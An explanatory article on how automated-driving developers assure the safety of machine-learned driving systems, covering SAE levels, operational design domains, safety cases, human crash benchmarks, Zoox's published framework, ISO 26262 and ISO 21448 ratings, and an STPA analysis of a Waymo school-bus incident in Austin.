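# How carmakers and robotaxi companies assure AI driving systems, and what they disclose

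## Automated driving, the AI inside it, and what a safety case is

Automated driving means handing some or all of the work of driving to hardware and software in the vehicle. The public sees it in driverless taxis and trucks, and in ordinary cars that steer and control their own speed while the driver keeps watch. In both, much of the software is built with machine learning, meaning engineers train it on data instead of writing out its rules. A company that wants to put such software on public roads has to decide when it is safe enough and justify that decision to regulators and other road users. Engineers call this work safety assurance.

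### Who is watching the road

The shared vocabulary for automated driving comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering association SAE International. Its six levels describe how the work of driving is divided between a person and a machine, though people often read them as a ranking of how clever the car is.

| Level | Who watches the road | Who copes when the system fails | Example |
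|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Car with emergency braking only |
| 1 | Driver | Driver | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | Driver | Driver | GM Super Cruise, Ford BlueCruise |
| 3 | System | A person, when asked | Traffic-jam system on a motorway |
| 4 | System | System | Waymo robotaxi |
| 5 | System, on any road a person could drive | System | None exists |

The most important boundary is between Levels 2 and 3. SAE's formal name for Level 2 is "partial driving automation", though the everyday term is "driver assistance". A Level 2 car may steer for an hour without needing a correction, but the human is still the driver because the system can recognise only some of what happens on a road. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the SAE standard, puts it this way, "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". From Level 3 upwards, the system does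 all the driving within its set conditions and is called an automated driving system, or ADS.

At Level 3, conditional automation, the person may look away but must respond to a request to take over. SAE compares this to a fire alarm, which people notice without watching it. If a radar fails, for example, the ADS prompts the person to take over and keeps driving at reduced speed for several seconds to give them time. At Level 4 a person may not respond, so the system has to bring the vehicle to a stable stop by itself, sometimes in its lane and sometimes off the road.

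Level 4 vehicles do get another kind of human help, called remote assistance. An employee elsewhere gives advice, for instance by drawing a path around unexpected roadworks, and the ADS does the steering and braking. This help is routine. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, analysed California data showing 161,824 remote assistance stops by Waymo cars in the third quarter of 2026, about four for every hundred rides.

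The SAE levels assign roles according to how the system is designed, so a driver who falls asleep at Level 2 still has the role of driver. Who pays or goes to court after a crash is a legal question, and SAE warns that its terms may differ from legal ones. The manufacturer chooses the level, but an outsider who doubts it can ask what the car is built to do if the human does nothing.

### The operational design domain

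A level of automation means little without the conditions attached to it. Driverless airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades, but on enclosed tracks where nothing can get in their way. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to drive, including road types, places, speeds, weather and light. One of SAE's examples is a driverless truck that carries parts from a sea port to a distribution centre 30 miles away, along one prescribed route and only in daytime. The truck is outside its ODD at nightfall or on a diversion, even if the road looks the same. Systems at Levels 3 and 4 must detect these limits themselves and must not engage beyond them.

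Companies can also shrink an ODD. In November 2026 Waymo took freeways out of its service across the United States. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) attributes the pause to repeated construction-zone incidents and the intervention of California regulators. According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), the recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none with a collision or injury. The episode also exposes a weakness in the concept. A company can easily write "not under construction" into an ODD, as SAE does in one of its examples, but the car still has to recognise the closure early enough to stay out of it.

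### One pedestrian, four stages

Suppose a car is travelling at 40 km/h, about 11 metres a second, when a man steps off the kerb 20 metres ahead. In the classic design, the car responds using four pieces of software that run in sequence.

The first step is perception. Cameras, and on many driverless vehicles also radar and laser ranging (lidar), take raw measurements, which neural networks turn into a list of objects. One object might be a pedestrian 20 metres ahead, walking towards the lane at 1.4 metres a second. The next step, prediction, estimates what he might do, for example with a probability of 80% that he keeps walking, 15% that he stops and 5% that he turns back.

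Planning works out how the car should respond. At its present speed, the car would reach the man in 1.8 seconds, and in that time he would cover 2.5 metres, which would put him roughly in front of the bonnet. The planner compares candidate paths (hold speed, swerve, brake) for collision risk, legality and comfort, and selects braking at 4 metres per second squared. The braking distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, about 15.4 metres. The car covers another 2.2 metres in the fifth of a second before the brakes take effect, so it stops 2.4 metres short of him. Control, the last stage, converts the plan into brake pressure and steering angle and corrects for error many times a second. The whole cycle keeps repeating, so the plan changes if the man jumps back.

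If the perception system misclassifies him as a signpost for half a second, the car travels another 5.6 metres before braking. It must then brake harder, at about 5 metres per second squared, to avoid hitting him.

An end-to-end model replaces the four stages with a single learned system that takes in sensor data and produces a path. In the simplest version, engineers train it on a very large number of clips of human driving, adjusting its parameters until its path resembles the one the human took. Nobody writes a rule about pedestrians, so the model produces a braking path at the kerb because similar images in the training data came just before a human braked. It doesn't need to contain anything that corresponds to "pedestrian, 1.4 metres a second". Tesla adopted this approach for city streets in early 2024, with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software.

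An end-to-end model can use information that a list of objects leaves out, such as the man's glance at his phone or the lean of his shoulders. But its failures are harder to diagnose. If a four-stage car brakes late, engineers can check the log to find out whether perception missed the man or the planner chose badly. An end-to-end model has no such intermediate results to inspect unless its designers add extra outputs for the purpose. The stages of a modern pipeline are also largely learned, so the difference is in how many places engineers can look for the fault.

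### Why learned software defeats the usual checks

Carmakers have long assured software by writing requirements, reviewing the code against them, testing each part and then testing the whole. Engineers draw this process as a V, with design on the way down and testing on the way up. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem et al., 2025), a position paper by researchers from TU Braunschweig and companies including Mercedes-Benz, cites the safety engineer Philip Koopman's remark that "Machine Learning breaks the Vee". The reasoning is Bayesian in that a rigorous process gives engineers strong grounds to believe a product is safe before anyone tests it, and the tests then confirm or refute that belief. Without the process, engineers have to rely almost entirely on the tests to judge whether the product is safe.

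The first problem is that no one can specify, in pixels, everything that counts as a pedestrian, which is why engineers train a model instead. The industry standard on AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, includes this in its definition of an AI model, which produces its predictions "without being completely defined by human knowledge". The training data serve as the specification, and nobody has a full list of what they leave out.

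Reading the code does not help either, because a neural network's program is mostly repeated arithmetic and its behaviour comes from its parameters, of which the largest models have trillions. A reviewer could check every line and learn nothing about how the car responds to a pedestrian in a dark coat at dusk. Testing a sample of conditions is also less informative for a learned model than for a simple formula. An engineer who gets good results from a braking formula at 30 and 50 km/h can argue that it will work at 40. Learned models are so nonlinear that, as Nolte and colleagues explain, a slight change in the input can change the output significantly, so a pass on one image is poor evidence that the model will pass on the next.

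Retraining also complicates testing. In conventional software, an engineer can often show that a change to one function doesn't affect the others. But a learned model uses many of the same parameters everywhere, so a training run meant to fix late braking at kerbs may also alter how the car enters a roundabout. Test results from one version therefore apply only partly to the next.

Nolte and colleagues think engineers blame AI for too much of this. They argue that public roads are an open world, where a car with entirely hand-written software would also meet situations its developers never imagined. They are right that nobody has a complete specification for a city street, whatever the software. But their argument applies much less to parameters that no one can read, or to changes that spread through the whole model, because the learned component introduces those problems.

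### Claim, argument, evidence

If no single check settles the matter, a company has to combine many partial ones and explain why together they are enough. That explanation is a safety case. Aurora's *An Overview of the Safety Case Framework* (2021), a presentation by the American developer of self-driving trucks, defines it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, for why a system is safe enough to do a particular job in particular surroundings. For the man at the kerb, a very small piece of one might run:

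- Claim: on the mapped streets of this district, at up to 40 km/h, the car poses no unreasonable risk to people who step off the kerb.
- Argument: a collision requires late detection, a wrong prediction, a bad plan or weak braking, and the company has brought each of these below a set limit.
- Evidence: detection results by lighting and clothing, simulated and track tests of people stepping out, brake measurements, and logs from supervised driving in the district.

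The layout helps a critic challenge specific parts of the argument. They can ask whether those four causes are the only ones (a parked van that hides the man until the last moment is a fifth), whether the track tests include children, and whether the evidence comes from the software version now on the road. Aurora calls an argument without evidence baseless and evidence without an argument trivial. A million miles without hitting a pedestrian, for example, proves little until someone shows that people stepped into the road during those miles.

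Safety cases predate robotaxis. Lord Cullen's 1990 report on the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster recommended them for the offshore industry, and rail, defence and nuclear engineers use versions of them. UL 4600, a dedicated standard for automated vehicles, followed in 2020. A safety case is an argument rather than a checklist, and it holds only for the system and conditions it names, so developers should re-examine it when they retrain a model or widen the ODD.

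Who gets to examine that argument before launch depends partly on the legal system. In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards and start selling them, and the federal regulator steps in afterwards with investigations and recalls. Europe uses type approval, in which a public authority examines the vehicle type before the first sale. China also requires approval in advance. Even in the United States, a design that cannot meet the federal standards needs an exemption, and states can require permits, as California does. Zoox, whose robotaxi has no steering wheel, won the first exemption that lets a company charge for rides in such a vehicle, with a cap of 2,500 cars a year, according to Popa (2026), in *Zoox wins first US approval to charge for no-wheel robotaxi rides*.

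### Who runs what in late 2026

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, is the largest American operator. It opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body. By September 2026 it was in 14 cities, according to Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026). That month its cars gave 1.53 million driverless rides in California alone. In October it dropped the waiting list in three of the 14 cities (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026). The November recalls covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the entire fleet.

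Amazon's Zoox, which is much smaller, is widening access in steps. It serves its first airport, in Las Vegas (Williams, 2026, *Zoox launches first airport robotaxi service in major milestone*), and has offered free rides in San Francisco (TechSpot, *Zoox is taking on Waymo in San Francisco with free rides*). In Atlanta its vehicles are on the streets but don't yet carry the public (CBS News, *Zoox brings robotaxis to Atlanta, with public rides still to come*). Hall (2026, *Zoox Robotaxi Launches in Santa Monica*) reported in late November that employees ride first in Santa Monica.

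Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in spring 2025. Within weeks it put an observer back in the front seat at the request of the truck's maker, Paccar. The observer did not drive, so the automation level stayed the same. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide are the main robotaxi operators, with driverless services in several large cities.

Tesla works on both driver assistance and automated driving. It sells Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Level 2 system despite the name, and in June 2025 it opened a robotaxi service in Austin, at first with an employee in the passenger seat. It plans to develop its driver-assistance system into a driverless one. Waymo, without naming Tesla, has called that general approach a "false summit" (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*). A system that needs a human to intervene once in 10,000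 miles will seem finished to an owner who sees it fail about once a year. But Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, and at that rate its cars would have needed about 3,300 interventions. Tesla says data from its customers' cars will close this gap in reliability.

Most other automation available to private buyers is also Level 2, including Super Cruise, BlueCruise, and the city-driving systems that Chinese makers such as Xpeng now fit to many models. Level 3 cars remain very rare. Mercedes-Benz put one on sale in Germany in 2022, and Chinese regulators gave their first conditional approvals, to two models, in December 2025.

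## Choosing the safety target

The safety case for the man at the kerb began with a claim that the car poses no unreasonable risk. The company can't use evidence to settle that claim until it decides how much risk is reasonable. The main standards it could choose are absence of unreasonable risk in general, fewer injuries overall than human drivers cause, and driving at least as safely as a competent and careful human. The same car can meet one of these standards and fail another.

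### Absence of unreasonable risk

Engineers' standard wording for the safety target is "absence of unreasonable risk", and Waymo uses it too. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) explains how the company decides that its cars meet this target. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) quotes an industry white paper that defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts".

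The definition is usefully broad. It covers harms that people object to but that barely affect injury statistics, such as a robotaxi blocking a fire engine, and a company working to this standard has to address them however good its averages are. But developers cannot look up society's moral concepts, so in practice they estimate what society will accept. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* objects that such definitions seem to give developers "an outsized vote".

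*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) examined UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping, and the EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles. Both define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and use human driving as the baseline for how much risk is acceptable.

*State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) includes several criteria from other industries. One of them, ALARP, requires a company to reduce risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable". Under ALARP, a robotaxi company would have to make a cheap fix even if its cars already crashed less than people do.

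### Fewer injuries than human drivers

Positive risk balance means that automated vehicles reduce the risk to road users, which includes having fewer crashes on average than an average human driver. The term comes from a 2017 report by a German ethics commission. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) notes that people typically express it as a lower death rate, and argues for counting major and minor injuries too.

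The case for requiring a fleet to injure fewer people than the drivers it replaces is that keeping such a fleet off the road would result in more injuries. Crash records can also disprove a claim that a fleet meets this target, which is harder to do with a claim that it poses no "unreasonable" risk.

The average driver is a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk or exhausted. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that attentive, sober drivers have 1 crash per million miles, impaired drivers have 10, and impaired drivers cover 5% of all miles. The average is then 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10, or 1.45 crashes per million miles. A robotaxi with 1.2 crashes per million miles would crash 17% less often than the average driver but 20% more often than attentive, sober drivers.

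A good average can also hide a specific failing. In July 2026 Zoox recalled all 105 of its robotaxis. Their software might not detect and respond to heavy smoke, according to the recall report published by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. One car had driven into an active fire scene in Las Vegas, according to The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026). Almost any attentive driver would have noticed the smoke, but roadside fires are so rare that this failing would hardly change a fleet's crashes per mile.

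Total injury counts also don't show who gets hurt. Suppose human drivers in a district injure 100 people a year, 80 in vehicles and 20 on foot. If an automated fleet doing the same driving injured 40 people in vehicles and 30 on foot, the total would fall by 30% while pedestrian injuries rose by half. Pedestrians would have good reason to object, since they would face more risk so that other people could be safer. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper from the UK Department for Transport, proposes the principle that self-driving vehicles should avoid any disproportionate increase in risk to any group.

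That district is made up, but automated cars do crash differently from human-driven ones. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared American reports of driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 with police-reported human ones. Collisions in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up less than half as large a share of the driverless crashes as of the human ones. The method can't show whether any type of crash became more or less frequent per mile. Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), whose study Jang discusses, did compare the odds of crashing in matched conditions, though they mixed automated vehicles with driver-assistance ones. These vehicles did better than human-driven ones in most scenarios but crashed 5.25 times as often at dawn and dusk, a weakness that an overall figure would hide.

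Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, calls a reduction in net statistical harm "only the starting point". According to Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer*, Families for Safe Streets, an American group founded by people whose relatives had been killed or seriously injured in traffic crashes, proposed in June 2026 that automated vehicles be at least ten times safer than human drivers on average before full-scale commercial deployment. In the invented district, this would cap all injuries at 10 a year, so pedestrian injuries would have to fall by at least half. A fleet that was only five times safer would have to wait, and each year of delay would mean 80 injuries that it could have prevented.

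### A competent and careful human driver

Comparing the car with a good driver excludes drunk and exhausted drivers from the benchmark. The new UN rules for automated driving systems, Regulation 185, combine this standard with the general one. Connected Automated Driving reported that the January 2026 draft requires a system to be free from unreasonable risk and to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. According to the notice the United Nations (2026) sent on 30 July, the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months.

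Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses nearly the same phrase, and the government has spent years asking people what it means. Most described driving behaviour, and the Department for Transport sorted the answers into five groups: controlling the vehicle, spotting and reacting to hazards, obeying traffic rules, dealing with other road users, and adapting to road conditions. For lane-keeping systems, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more precise definition, a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. Waymo (2022) uses a computer model of an attentive driver who avoids collisions better than a typical person does.

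A company can test much of this standard before launch, without waiting for injuries to accumulate. The standard would also cover the smoke problem, since failing to notice a fire is careless driving however rarely it happens. It also fits the way people already judge drivers. In workshops for the department, members of the public were more willing to accept the benchmark once they understood that it was set above the level of the average driver.

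The weak point is the step from good behaviour to good results. The department reasons that if a vehicle behaves as careful and competent drivers do, the fleet will be as safe as they are and road safety will improve. That inference is fair for human drivers, because an examiner who sees a candidate brake properly for three pedestrians can assume the candidate will recognise a fourth. A learned perception system might mistake the fourth for a signpost, so an examiner would need to test it on far more cases before drawing the same conclusion.

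The standard is also vague in a way that no list of behaviours can fix. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* considers a still higher bar, the professional driver, and objects that it depends on an idea of reasonableness without explaining how that would work for a machine. The same objection applies to "careful". UN Regulation 157 tries to define the idea with two mathematical driver models, but researchers are still checking whether such models are careful, as Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025) do in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*. For example, a model that can only do nothing or brake fully can't represent a driver who slows down earlier because the pavement is crowded.

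The law reform commissions that advised the British government also floated a standard based on blame: as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault. Automated cars would probably do well on it. Jang found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, automated vehicles were hit about eight times for every time they hit another vehicle, while the split for human drivers was even. But a blame standard gives no credit for preventing crashes that would have been someone else's fault, as careful drivers do when they avoid braking sharply in front of a tailgater. Jang saw no sign in the data that sharp braking explains the ratio for automated vehicles.

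For now, the UN is leaving the choice of method to manufacturers. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises wording that experts proposed in July 2026 for the guidance to Regulation 185. Under this wording, the competent and careful driver is a general concept, and manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply it, including any national differences. They may use a reference driver, a set of behaviours or a combination, and no single approach is presumed to be better. The guidance is still a draft and may be adopted in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

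This flexibility is sensible while nobody knows which method works best. But it also lets two companies claim to meet the careful-driver level after measuring against quite different drivers, so outsiders need to ask which driver each company used.

### Building a human benchmark

A human benchmark is a rate, usually crashes of a given severity divided by miles driven. Measuring both accurately takes a lot of work. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) describes how Waymo's researchers did it.

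Police data understate how often human drivers crash because people do not report every crash. In the United States, police receive no report of about 60% of crashes that only damage property and 32% of those that injure someone. Robotaxi operators, by contrast, must report almost every contact, and their sensors detect nearly all of them. To correct for this difference, an analyst can divide the police figure for injury crashes by 0.68, the share that police learn about. For the three cities where Waymo then operated, the correction raised the human benchmark from 1.92 to 2.80 vehicles in injury crashes per million miles. A robotaxi fleet with a rate of 2.3 would be 20% above the benchmark before the correction and 18% below it afterward.

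The uncertainty is much larger for minor bumps. Corrected police data for San Francisco give about 10.5 crashed vehicles per million miles, while a study of instrumented cars there, mostly used for ride-hailing, found 64.9. A company's claim about "all collisions" therefore depends heavily on which of these benchmarks it picked, since they differ sixfold. Comparing only police-recorded crashes for both human-driven and automated vehicles is more reliable, but it leaves fewer automated crashes to count.

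The human benchmark also has to come from similar roads. Police-reported crash rates ranged from 3.39 per million miles in Los Angeles to 5.86 in San Francisco. Kusano and colleagues therefore used crashes from the counties where Waymo drove, kept only passenger vehicles on surface streets, and weighted each city by Waymo's mileage there. Waymo has also used a benchmark built from more than 600,000 insurance claims over 125 billion miles, which the researchers matched by zip code.

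Even a well-matched comparison of injury rates can make a driverless fleet look safer than it is, because many of its cars are empty. Jang found no passenger aboard in 52% of driverless crashes, whereas a human-driven car always has at least a driver inside. Jang estimates that this accounts for about 42% of the difference between driverless and human-driven cars in how often a crash injures someone.

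A benchmark for careful drivers is even harder to set. The British draft principles call for data that sufficiently represent drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. An analyst can remove drunk drivers' crashes from the police records, but cannot calculate an exact crash rate for everyone else, because ordinary mileage statistics do not show how many miles people drove drunk.

### Zoox's recipe on two kinds of road

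Zoox published its method in August 2026, and CleanTechnica's *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* reprints the company's summary. Zoox estimates how many miles its vehicles will drive per collision, per injury and per death, counting harm to anyone involved. Its benchmark for human drivers draws on a federal sample of police-reported crashes, the federal register of fatal crashes, a large study of everyday driving and federal estimates of miles travelled. Zoox separates these data by road speed and weights them to match the roads its robotaxis use.

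Zoox gives no figures, so this example uses invented ones. Suppose human drivers cause 2.5 injuries per million miles on 25 mph streets, which have junctions and pedestrians, and 1.0 on 55 mph roads.

| Where the miles are driven | Share at 25 mph | Share at 55 mph | Injuries per million miles | Miles per injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole country | 40% | 60% | 1.6 | 625,000 |
| Robotaxi district | 80% | 20% | 2.2 | 455,000 |

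The district benchmark is 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 2.2 injuries per million miles. A robotaxi that causes 2.0 injuries per million miles is 25% worse than the national benchmark but 9% better than the district one, which is the fair comparison because it covers the roads the robotaxi drives on.

Zoox expresses its results in miles per event, which makes it easy to miscalculate the human benchmark. Human drivers go 400,000 miles per injury on the slow streets and a million on the fast roads. A weighted average of those two numbers is 520,000, which is too high and would make the same robotaxi appear to fail. The analyst has to average the injury rates first and then convert the result to miles per injury.

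Even after matching by speed, a fleet that worked mainly late at night, for example, would need a further adjustment. Zoox also accepts that a rate cannot cover rare emergencies, so its vehicles must do at least as well as "nominal human drivers" in a separate set of simulated emergencies. In effect, the company combines a comparison against average crash data with something close to the careful-driver standard.

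### Can anyone fail "significantly safer"?

Zoox's target is to be "significantly safer" than a human driver. As The Next Web pointed out, the company doesn't say how much safer that is, or what figure its fleet has reached. The robotaxi in the example was 9% better than human drivers on the same roads. Its maker could call that significant, and no outsider could show otherwise. Outsiders also wouldn't know if the maker had privately aimed for 50% and missed.

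The best defense of Zoox's safety target is that it includes numbers the company can fail to meet. Before any safety-relevant change to software, hardware or operations, Zoox checks its combined risk estimate against quantitative targets, and it does not release a change that misses them. Because Zoox publishes its method, critics can also rebuild the benchmark. Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) similarly says that the framework proves nothing about the robotaxi but gives outsiders something concrete to examine. The target's wording also sets a minimum standard, since a fleet that injured more people than human drivers do on the same roads would plainly fail it.

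A defender of Zoox could add that Britain's Department for Transport decided against a numerical target. The department argues that early fleets will be too small to produce statistically significant results, and that crash figures arrive too late to inform a decision about launch. Zoox's mileage illustrates the first problem. Qi Hommes, Zoox's vice-president in charge of system design, told Axios that 3 million miles of driving had given the company "quite a high confidence" in its predictions. At the invented rate of 2.2 injuries per million miles, human drivers would cause between six and seven injuries over that distance, and a fleet twice as safe would cause about three. But a fleet no safer than human drivers would have three or fewer by luck about one time in ten. Deaths are far too rare to measure over 3 million miles.

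These are good reasons for a regulator not to demand statistical proof of a number before launch, but they don't justify a company withholding a number it already uses. The reply therefore supports the word "safer", which outsiders can test as the miles build up, but gives little support for "significantly". A company can also lower an unpublished target without anyone noticing. Zoox could meet most of the objection by publishing its target for each level of severity as a ratio to the human benchmark, which would reveal very little about how its software works.

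## Finding the hazards and applying the engineering standards

A safety target limits how much risk a car may pose. To work out what could push the car past that limit, engineers start by listing hazards, which are states of the vehicle that could end in a crash, such as drifting out of its lane. A broken wire might cause the drift and a head-on collision might follow, but engineers rate the drift itself because one hazard can have hundreds of causes.

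The international standard ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics, and a second, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when every part works as designed.

### Rating a malfunction under ISO 26262

Carmakers rarely publish their hazard ratings, but NHTSA paid for a full set. In *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018) applied ISO 26262 to a generic system that steers a car along its lane. They did the work in 2015 and 2016. The standard's second edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), kept the same rating scheme.

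They first listed the system's functions, such as detecting the left lane marking. For each function, they asked what would happen if it stopped, did too much, did too little, cut in and out, worked in the wrong direction, started without being requested or got stuck. This technique is called a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). Using it and a newer method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, they identified five hazards. In the first, the system steers too little and the car leaves its lane or the road.

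The rating depends on the driving situation. For a car doing 100 to 130 km/h on a divided highway, they scored this hazard on three scales:

- Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, injuries that people may not survive. A car that leaves the road at this speed could hit something rigid, so the score is S3.
- Exposure runs from E0 to E4. It measures how often cars are in the situation, and has nothing to do with how often the part fails. Cars spend more than a tenth of their operating time driving like this, which makes it E4.
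- Controllability runs from C0 to C3 and measures how easily the people involved can avoid the harm. An attentive driver can steer back, so the score is C1.

A lookup table in the standard converts the three scores into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A, the least demanding, to D. If all three scores are above zero, the level depends only on their sum. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A, and anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. This hazard totals 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, so it gets ASIL B. The level determines how strictly the company must design and check every part that helps prevent the hazard.

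The result changes when nobody is ready to steer:

| Who could correct the drift | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | ASIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive driver (Level 2) | S3 | E4 | C1 | B |
| Driver who has stopped watching (Level 2) | S3 | E4 | C3 | D |
| Nobody (Level 4) | S3 | E4 | C3 | D |

Becker and colleagues found no clear guidance in ISO 26262 on how to score controllability at Levels 4 and 5. They assumed C3 throughout because some of those cars have no steering wheel, and all five hazards were then rated D. With an attentive driver, four had been rated B. The fifth, steering too much, was already rated D because a sudden swerve is hard to correct even for someone watching the road.

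This affects the hardware a company has to fit. A lane-centring system can respond to a fault by switching itself off if a driver is paying attention, but a driverless car has to keep steering. It can do this, for example, by using three controllers and following the output that at least two agree on. The ratings also become less useful for setting priorities, because controllability no longer distinguishes between hazards.

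### Harm when every part works

Becker and colleagues studied perception failures, including those in poor light, only where faulty electronics caused them. This excludes a large share of the danger from learned software, such as the failure in the kerb example, where the perception system misclassified a man as a signpost even though nothing had broken.

ISO 21448 calls the handling of such cases "safety of the intended functionality". Analysts look for a weakness in the design and for a triggering condition, something on the road that exposes the weakness. Suppose a perception system has learned to ignore steam rising from manholes, because braking for it would risk rear-end collisions. Thick smoke from a burning car looks similar, so the car drives into it even though the camera, network and brakes are all working correctly. Building the camera to ASIL D would not prevent this, because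 the camera would deliver the same picture, only more reliably. Zoox's smoke recall involved this general kind of weakness.

The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether the car handles them safely:

| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Manhole steam, which the car has passed in tests | Thick smoke, once someone has thought of it or met it |
| Unknown | Odd scenes nobody has considered, which the car would handle | Odd scenes nobody has considered, which the car would get wrong |

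Engineers deal with a known hazardous scenario by changing the design. They might train the network on images of smoke, or make the car slow down when it cannot see far. They could also exclude fire scenes from the ODD, provided the car can recognise them in time. Once tests show that the change works, the scenario counts as known and safe, at least until the network is retrained.

The unknown hazardous scenarios are harder, because engineers have to find them first. They do this by driving, searching recorded data and generating unusual combinations in simulation. Each discovery adds to the list of known hazards, so in a healthy programme that list grows before it shrinks. Managers who reward a short list discourage engineers from looking. Under the standard, some hazardous scenarios may remain unknown as long as the company can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

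A company can use a statistical method called Good–Turing estimation to estimate roughly how much it has yet to find. Suppose a fleet records 10,000 unusual encounters and sorts them into types, and 200 of those types appear exactly once. The estimated share of future unusual encounters that will be of a type new to the fleet is then 200 in 10,000, or 2%. The estimate holds only while the roads stay similar, and it doesn't show how dangerous the new types will be. It also depends on someone noticing that an encounter was unusual, so nothing is recorded when a car mistakes smoke for steam and drives on.

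### STPA and the school bus in Austin

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the American engineer Nancy Leveson developed, treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts draw a diagram of who or what gives each instruction and what information comes back, then ask how each instruction could be unsafe. *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019) lists four ways: giving the instruction, not giving it, giving it at the wrong time, and continuing it for too long or stopping it too soon.

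On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. According to the NTSB, the federal body that investigates transport accidents, the car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, but there was no crash.

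In an STPA diagram, the agent's "No" is an instruction, since it lets the car go. The four ways it could be unsafe look like this:

| The agent's answer | What could follow |
|---|---|
| "No", while the stop arms are out | The car passes children who are crossing |
| No answer at all | The car waits, perhaps in front of a fire engine |
| "No", correct when the agent looked but late to arrive | The bus has put its arms out in the meantime |
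| "No", which the car goes on applying | The car passes the same bus at its next stop |

Next the analysts look for causes. In Austin the agent's video might have been delayed or too coarse. Another car had just passed the bus in the right-hand lane, which could have made passing seem allowed. The software might have trusted the agent over its own cameras. An analyst would investigate each of these possibilities, but the NTSB's preliminary account does not identify any of them as the cause. For each one, analysts can propose a safeguard, such as barring the car from passing while its own cameras detect an extended stop arm, whatever the agent says.

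Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an older method, works upwards from the parts. Engineers list the ways each part can fail, such as a camera losing power or a radio link dropping out, and what would follow. Even a complete FMEA of the hardware could miss the Austin incident, in which the communication link worked and the car received an answer to its question.

A fault tree works down from the accident to its causes, joining them with "and" and "or". For the car to pass the bus illegally, the software must request help and the agent must answer wrongly. Suppose the software requests help at 1 bus in 100 and agents get 1 question in 1,000 wrong. Multiplying the two gives one illegal pass per 100,000 buses. But the software requests help when a scene is hard to read, and the agent sees much the same scene. If agents get 1 in 10 of those hard questions wrong, the car passes 1 bus in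 1,000 illegally, a hundred times as many. An analyst who notices this dependence can build it into a fault tree. STPA makes it easier to notice because the diagram shows the software and the agent relying on the same cameras.

Some evidence suggests that STPA finds more than traditional methods do. *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) reports that it identifies a larger set of causes, many of which involve no failure. Becker and colleagues used both STPA and FMEA on their lane-centring system. They identified 53 failure modes and 211 potential faults with FMEA, and 48 unsafe control actions and 1,005 causal factors with STPA. These totals exaggerate the difference, because about 600 of the causal factors are outside disturbances or interference from neighbouring parts, such as vibration and moisture, that recur across components.

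As a safety measure, many lane-centring systems switch off when the driver stops paying attention. The analysis classed this as one of the 48 unsafe actions because it can leave nobody steering.

What STPA finds still depends on which parts of the system its users choose to analyse. *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024), a German study, used the method to find triggering conditions for a Level 4 vehicle. Its control diagram showed remote operation to be an important source of dangerous behaviour. The study nevertheless excluded human error and concentrated on the vehicle's surroundings, because assuring remote operation raises special problems. That is reasonable for a demonstration of the method, but a company with remote staff must analyse their errors too.

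### Joining the pieces: ISO/TS 5083

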